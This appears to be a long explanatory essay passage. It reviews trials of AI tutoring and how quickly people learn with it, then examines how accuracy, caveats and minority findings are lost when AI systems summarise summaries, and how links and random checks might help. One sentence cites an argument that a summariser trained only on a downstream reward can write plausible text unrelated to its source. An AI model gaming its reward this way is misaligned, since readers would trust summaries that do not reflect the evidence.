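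The class was a demanding comparison because the course was already "very, very well taught", according to Miller in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). However, students took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. The researchers saw the tutor mainly as a way to introduce topics, leaving class time for harder problems.

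### Trials with newer AI models

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of the recent trials. The researchers, who work at Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 people, mostly through the company's student platform. Each participant took a practice version of the verbal or mathematical part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second version of the test.

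The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the videos did, or about two more correct answers out of 27. The effect size was roughly 0.4, measured against the spread in how much people improved. Human tutors raised scores by 0.58 percentage points more than the AI tutors. Northcutt and colleagues considered that difference small enough to call the two equivalent overall, but they couldn't establish equivalence on the verbal part alone.

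People who watched videos weren't studying, so the trial doesn't show that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour of solving practice problems alone. It also doesn't measure the gain from explanation. But if students learn about as much in an hour from an AI tutor as from a human one, AI tutors probably save them about as much time.

A smaller British trial also found AI tutoring at least as good as human tutoring. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested a model on 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Pupils who had chatted with the model solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had chatted with human tutors. However, human experts supervised the model, and they checked and could rewrite every message before a pupil saw it.

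Two recent reviews of AI tutoring in surgery report less clear results. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 people and found that AI tutoring improved skills slightly more than expert teaching. The review reports little confidence in this result, and the people with AI tutors reported more mental effort that didn't help them learn. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students. In one trial, AI tutoring led to better performance than human teaching, while another found no significant difference.

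### When AI help slows learning

Students can also use AI to avoid work they would have learned from. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

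One group of pupils practised with a version of ChatGPT that would give answers. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that they solved 48% more practice problems than pupils who worked alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. A second group, whose version gave hints but not answers, solved 127% more practice problems, yet did no better on the test than pupils who had worked alone. For the same study time, even the hints-only version therefore had an explanation gain of about 1, meaning no gain.

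The harm came from how pupils used the model, so a better model won't necessarily prevent it. A model that is always right could make copying its answers even more tempting.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which Heidari and Mohseni cite as a warning, found something similar among professionals. In the study, published as Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers had to write two features with Trio, a programming library new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. They then scored 50% on a quiz about the work, while those without AI scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

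The result depended on what the engineers asked for. The four who let the assistant write all the code finished fastest but did poorly on the quiz. Seven others asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They made many errors but fixed them on their own, scored well, and were faster than every group except the one that delegated everything. These groups are very small, and more skilled engineers may have asked better questions.

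The same difficulty arises in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse after the researchers took it away, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The experiment also varied the price of help, and people used it more when the price was lower.

Northcutt and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which people did better on a knowledge test after studying and writing with AI. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that AI improves people's immediate work, while their later ability to work without it stays the same or falls.

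### What students remember later

A time saving may be temporary if students forget the material sooner. Suppose a tutor cuts the time needed to learn something from 100 hours to 50, but a year later the student needs 25 hours to relearn it, which she would not have needed after the slower course. Learning the material has then taken her 75 hours, and the explanation gain has fallen from 2 to 1.3.

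Lovett and colleagues tried to check retention by inviting 60 of the statistics students back the following autumn, but only 11 came. The six accelerated students still scored 72% on the reasoning test after seven months, and the other five students scored 67% after five months. Both groups had kept what they had learned, but 11 people are far too few for a firm conclusion.

Northcutt and colleagues didn't test retention, partly because AI tutors go out of date faster than researchers can finish a long study. That is a weak reason, because human memory doesn't change with each new model. A study of last year's tutors would still show whether students who learn quickly also forget quickly.

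### From time savings to years

The table converts the results into explanation gains. A figure below 1 means that people learned less in the same time.

| Teaching | Compared with | Explanation gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lisp tutor | Working alone | 1.8 |
| Carnegie Mellon's accelerated statistics course | Ordinary course | 1.9 to 2.6 |
| Statistics website at public universities | Ordinary course | 1.3 |
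| DARPA's Digital Tutor | Classroom training | At least 2.2 |
| Harvard's AI physics tutor | Problem-solving class | Up to 2.9 |
| ChatGPT that gives hints | Practising alone | About 1 |
| ChatGPT that gives answers | Practising alone | Below 1 |

A reasonable estimate is that good tutoring speeds up learning by a factor of 1.3 to 3, with 2 as the best single guess. The higher figures come mostly from small studies or from researchers who tested their own tutors, so the true value is more likely to be below 2 than above it. If the number of experts grows by 4% a year, as in the earlier calculations, these gains add the following amounts of time before experts fall behind.

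| Explanation gain | Output grows 20% a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.8 years | 5 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 4.8 years | 13 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 7.7 years | 20 months | 6 months |

Good tutoring is worth several years in a field whose output grows as fast as submissions to Elsevier did in 2025, but less than two years in a field whose output doubles every year. A true gain of 4 would add only about five months to the longest delay in the middle column.

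### Experts learning new research

These figures assume that tutoring helps experts as much as it helps students, which nobody has shown. In nearly all the trials, people learned established material with known answers. Carnegie Mellon's course designers could write feedback for particular mistakes because instructors had watched students make them for years. Nobody yet knows what mistakes mathematicians will make with a week-old proof. An AI tutor might also explain the proof incorrectly, and its pupil would struggle to notice.

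Mathematicians have one advantage over other scientists here. If a reader is unsure whether a step she has worked out is valid, the tutor can translate it into Lean and check it. This gives her the kind of immediate feedback that students get from good software, although the check doesn't show whether she has grasped the main idea.

Learning one subject faster doesn't seem to make people better at learning the next. When the 11 statistics students came back, Lovett and colleagues also asked them to read a short passage about an unfamiliar method and answer questions on it. Both groups averaged 7 points out of 9.

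There is very little evidence about people at the top of a field. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts improved, but the study had no comparison group. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users can get AI help on the site, so two users with very different skills may submit equally good programs. Yao linked their records to two major contests that ban AI and watch the entrants. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to add to their practice and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. But Yao only observed what people chose to do, so the study can't show whether AI made any of them learn faster.

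A direct test would time experts as they learn a recent result, half of them with an AI tutor, until each can explain the argument, adapt it and find a planted error. Researchers would test them again six months later. If study times typically vary by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, about 70 mathematicians would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting an explanation gain of 1.5. At 75 hours each, the study would take 5,250 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work for one person. That is about a tenth of the 54,150 hours it would take to study OpenAI's October manuscripts once at the same pace.

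### Whether better models will teach better

Optimists expect tutors to improve along with AI models. Northcutt and colleagues gave their tutors only two simple prompts and think their results may understate what AI can do. DARPA's Digital Tutor suggests that a carefully designed tutor can achieve much more than an ordinary chatbot. A future tutor might keep a record of everything its pupil has studied, as Kim and colleagues propose, and base each explanation on that record.

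The optimists' strongest argument is that AI tutoring is cheap. In *StudentBench*, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B taught about as well as human tutors for less than seven cents a session. At that price, people who could never afford a tutor might be able to learn research mathematics. If that doubled the number of people who can study new results, and machine output doubled every year, humans would fall behind another 13 months later.

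But the trial provides little evidence that more capable models teach better. GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session, and students learned less from it than from the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human experts disliked the lesson plans of some models that produced gains equal to those of human tutors. In mathematics, students whose tutor replied faster sent more messages, solved more practice problems and improved more. The amount of practice may therefore matter more than the tutor's ability, at least for the GRE, which even small models can handle. A tutor teaching a new proof would need to be capable enough to understand it.

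Students also have to do some of the work themselves. Anthropic suggests that effort, and even getting "painfully stuck", is probably important for mastering a skill. Suppose a finding takes 100 hours to learn, of which 60 are spent on confusing passages and missing background and 40 on practice and review. If a tutor eliminated the first 60 hours, the explanation gain would be 2.5. A gain of 10 would also require cutting practice and review to 10 hours, but people need much of that time to remember what they have learned.

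## What is lost in summaries of summaries

Even with excellent tutors, people will have time to study only a small part of what AI systems produce, and they will know the rest from summaries, if at all. Every way of handling the backlog relies on summaries. An official who learns only the facts that could change her decision gets them from someone's summary of the evidence. Experts who rank results usually read short descriptions first, and specialists describe their work to each other in outline. People who use a checked result without understanding it still need a short account of what was found and when it applies.

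A reader can check a summary of one paper against the paper in about an hour. A report on a million papers has to summarize other summaries, and no one can read all the papers and summaries it is based on.

### Split, summarise, join, repeat

*BookAsSumQA* (2025) describes two ways to summarise a book that is too long for an AI model to read at once. Both split the text into chunks. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, then repeatedly combines and condenses the summaries until one is left. In incremental updating, it reads the chunks in order and rewrites a single running summary after each one. *ORACLE* (2025) applies hierarchical merging to news. Its model summarises groups of related articles, then turns those summaries into a briefing on broad trends. If a group is too long, the model first summarises it in batches, which adds another layer of summaries.

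Merging summaries suits a large literature better than adding chunks to one summary in sequence, because each claim goes through fewer rewrites. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) points out that when a model adds chunks one after another, it may rewrite the earliest ones almost as many times as there are chunks. With 100 chunks, a claim in the first summary would go through 99 more rewrites. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping the claim accurate, the claim would have about a 0.6% chance of staying accurate through all of them.

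Now suppose that AI systems reduce a million papers to one report by merging 20 documents into one at each layer.

| Layer | Documents left | Claims still accurate, at 95% per layer | At 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 125 | 86% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 81% | 96% |
| 5 | 1 | 77% | 95% |

If each summariser reports 95% of claims correctly, almost a quarter of the claims in the final report are wrong after five layers of summary.

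The number of layers grows slowly as the number of papers increases. Five layers can cover 3.2 million papers, and each additional layer covers 20 times as many. If output doubled every year, the report would need another layer about every 4.3 years, so its accuracy would fall far more slowly than the share of findings people have time to study.

Lack of space is a bigger problem. If every document contains ten claims, the million papers contain ten million, and the report has room for ten. A few general statements might cover many of the others, as a good theory does, but the report will omit most particular findings.

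### Whether the layers fail independently

The 77% figure assumes that a still-accurate claim has the same 5% chance of becoming inaccurate at every layer. That assumption is doubtful, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

The share of claims that remain accurate would be higher if some claims were much easier to preserve than others. In the extreme case, a model always distorts the same 5% of claims and never distorts the rest. All the distortion then happens in the first layer of summary, and 95% of the claims remain accurate however many layers follow.

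An editing experiment suggests that damage slows down. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 AI models edit documents from 52 kinds of work and then undo their edits. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type and then merge them back. A perfect model would return the original document.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after one such round. If every round had independently removed the same share of the score, it would have scored 72% after ten rounds, but it scored 80.9%. About 80% of the total loss came from rare rounds in which a document lost at least ten points at once, and most of Gemini's documents never had one.

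The models were editing rather than summarising. Newer models probably do better, since scores after ten rounds rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, versions released 16 months apart.

The final report could be less accurate than the formula predicts because of how summarisers select claims. A summariser with little space will tend to pick striking claims, and a claim often becomes more striking when it loses its conditions. If distorted claims were twice as likely as accurate ones to be picked for the next layer, only about 34% of the claims in the final report would be accurate.

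Layers of summary written by the same model may also share its biases. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites research on chains of learners in which each sees only what the previous one produced. In that research's models, the material drifts from the evidence towards what the learners already expect. A summariser biased towards reporting that drugs work might err in the same direction at all five layers, so its errors would not cancel out.

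### Why a later summary cannot restore what is missing

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure in adults under 65, and the first summary leaves out the age limit. Someone who reads only that summary may guess that there was a limit but cannot know what it was.

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states this in general. Let X be the original papers, Y a summary of them, and Z a summary made only from Y. Then

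I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the amount of information, in bits, that Y provides about X. However clever the second summariser is, Z can't contain more information about the papers than Y does.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a version of the telephone game with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a 195-word invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received that message and did the same, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

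On average, about nine of the article's 26 facts survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, so a five-layer report would fall within the steepest part of the decline. The city's name always survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages usually disappeared within a few steps. Having the model rewrite the final message for a human reader recovered only 0.1 of a fact on average. The chain ended with about 50 words, so much of the loss came from shortening, as it would in any summary.

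A summary can be more useful than the original text even though it contains less information. *DTCRS* (2026) reports that layered summaries significantly improved AI models' answers to questions that required combining information from across a document. The summaries did not help with yes-or-no questions or questions whose answers the models could copy from the text, and sometimes made those answers worse.

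### Tests on whole books

The inequality applies only if the summariser has no other source of information. A model that read *Hamlet* during training could put back a scene that an earlier summary left out.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared how well GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 well-known books from the full text and from memory. Having the text generally helped, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were often better. Tests on famous books may therefore make AI summaries look more reliable than they would be for new research, which no model can remember. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may read long books better.

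Earlier tests were less encouraging. In 2021 OpenAI used a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of books and then summarise those summaries, and the results often read like lists of events. In 2024 readers of 26 recently published books checked 3,158 claims in AI summaries of those books and judged about 90% of the best model's claims to be faithful.

Checking a summary against its source is slow because finding an error may require comparing several pages. *LongNovel* (2026) tests how well errors in summaries of novels can be found, using passages of up to about 100,000 tokens and requiring the checker to compare chapters. Summaries of research are even harder to check, since the evidence against a claim may be in a different paper.

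### Four kinds of loss

A summary may present a finding as general when it holds only for certain patients, doses or materials. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the 200 abstracts and 100 medical articles they summarized. They looked for summaries that dropped a restriction on who or what a result covered, changed the result from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation.

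One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The conclusions in Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than those in the original abstracts. For the medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

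The high rates include some harmless changes, since a switch from "was associated" to "is associated" counted as broadening. The models are also out of date. But each further layer of summary can drop another condition and can't restore one already lost, so this loss grows with depth.

**Lost uncertainty.** In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them small, to reword single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. One report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for what the X-ray showed, and a model reworded this as a firm diagnosis. The models changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases when they paraphrased scientific findings, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Another AI model judged the changes. Its judgements were closer to the human average than a typical person's were,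 but people often disagreed with each other.

Repeated rewording made the medical sentences worse. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. If every pass had carried a separate 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, five passes would have affected 67%. With scientific sentences, most of the change came at the first pass.

Ghafouri and Ferrara started their chains with ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed about the same moderate confidence. So certainty doesn't keep rising with each step, but readers can no longer tell which claims had strong evidence.

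Some uncertainty is lost in a paper's abstract, before anyone else summarises the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) finds that in some fields, an AI model reads the main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use.

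Findings that only a minority of papers report can disappear very quickly as summaries are themselves summarised. Suppose 10,000 of the million papers report that a treatment causes some harm, the papers are grouped at random, and each summariser leaves out anything that fewer than three of its 20 documents mention. About 50 of the 50,000 first-layer summaries will mention the harm, and almost certainly none of the 2,500 second-layer summaries will. Grouping papers by subject would help, because the papers reporting harm would then mostly end up together.

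Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar loss when they passed along a balanced text with three views on how organisations should handle personal data. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned trade-offs. In other experiments, people found texts from such chains more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them. Readers would therefore be unlikely to suspect that anything was missing.

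A summariser can also link claims that the sources do not link. If one paper finds that a drug reduces inflammation, and another finds that depressed people have more inflammation, a merged summary might say that the drug relieves depression. Each merge brings more unrelated statements together, so the risk grows with each layer of summary. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites work by Ou and Lapata showing that merging can amplify invented content.

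*MaxIM* (2026) argues that if developers train a model by rewarding it only for summaries that help with a later task, it can succeed by writing plausible text that has little to do with the source.

Small errors can also accumulate until the story changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. One article was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, the story was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. Translating through French caused much less distortion, and stricter instructions and less random output also helped.

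### How people summarise summaries

Climate scientists have produced layered summaries for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks scientists to assess the literature in long chapters, then condense those into a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 papers. The chapters and their supporting material fill more than 2,000 pages, and the summary for policymakers fills about 30.

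The IPCC preserves uncertainty in its summaries by giving some words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. Statements in the short summary cite the chapter sections that support them. Government delegates approve that summary line by line, and the scientists make sure it still agrees with the chapters.

The IPCC's process can still lose information. In 2014 some governments objected to figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, and the figures were dropped from the policymakers' summary, though they remained in the full report. The process also misses some errors. A chapter in the 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from an environmental group's report, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

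Ordinary citation has far fewer safeguards. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that the protein β amyloid builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the disease inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim, ten of which had relevant experimental data. Four of those ten supported it and six weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data.

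Many authors cited reviews instead of experiments. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations in favour of the claim, and 95% of all chains went through four reviews by the same research group. One early paper had said that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come before other damage. No one had refuted the data critical of the claim in print, but other researchers mostly didn't cite them.

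In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) examined the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. In 60% to 80% of citation chains, the last document had no supporting data or didn't contain the number. Their own estimates ranged from 18% to 50% for crops (based on wheat and maize) and from 45% to 90% for water. In about 9% of the chains, an uncertain claim was later stated as fact, but in about 8% the opposite happened.

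### Links, parallel summaries and random checks

The most direct remedy is to link every claim in the final report to the original papers. A reader, or a later summariser, can then go back for what an earlier layer dropped, and the data processing inequality no longer applies. Ou and Lapata apply this idea by replacing intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source. *ConCise* (2026) proposes adding new conclusions to a list without rewriting the earlier ones. But the list grows with every round, so this method can't condense a million papers into one report.

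Links to sources help only if someone follows them. Nine of the 37 citations for one part of the β amyloid claim led to papers that contained nothing about it. An AI system could follow every link and flag such cases, though it might miss the same things as the summariser. Links also can't lead readers to papers that the report doesn't mention.

Comparing independent summaries of the same material can reveal some of these omissions. If two summarisers each miss an important finding 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. Two copies of one model may well miss the same findings, in which case the second adds almost nothing. Summarisers from different companies, or a mixture of people and AI systems, would be better. People could then study where the summaries disagree. Agreement is less informative, since most of the models that Peters and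 Chin-Yee tested erred in the same direction.

People can also check a random sample of the report's claims against the original papers. If 1% of the claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be about 5% (0.99^300). People who check 300 claims and find no errors can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the report's claims are wrong. At 20 minutes per claim, this would take 100 hours, however many papers the report covers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 claims without finding an error, which would take about 1,000 hours.

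The checkers have to check claims against the original papers, because a claim can match the summary it came from and still be wrong. They also have to draw a new sample for each report, since a model that did well on one subject may do badly on another.

Even if all 300 claims are perfect, the check cannot detect omissions, because the checkers took every claim from the report. To find omissions, they would have to draw papers at random from the original million and judge whether the report should have mentioned them. As with triage, a small random sample would usually miss a rare but crucial finding. It would take less work to choose 100 important minority findings in advance, without telling the summarisers, and count how many reach the final report.
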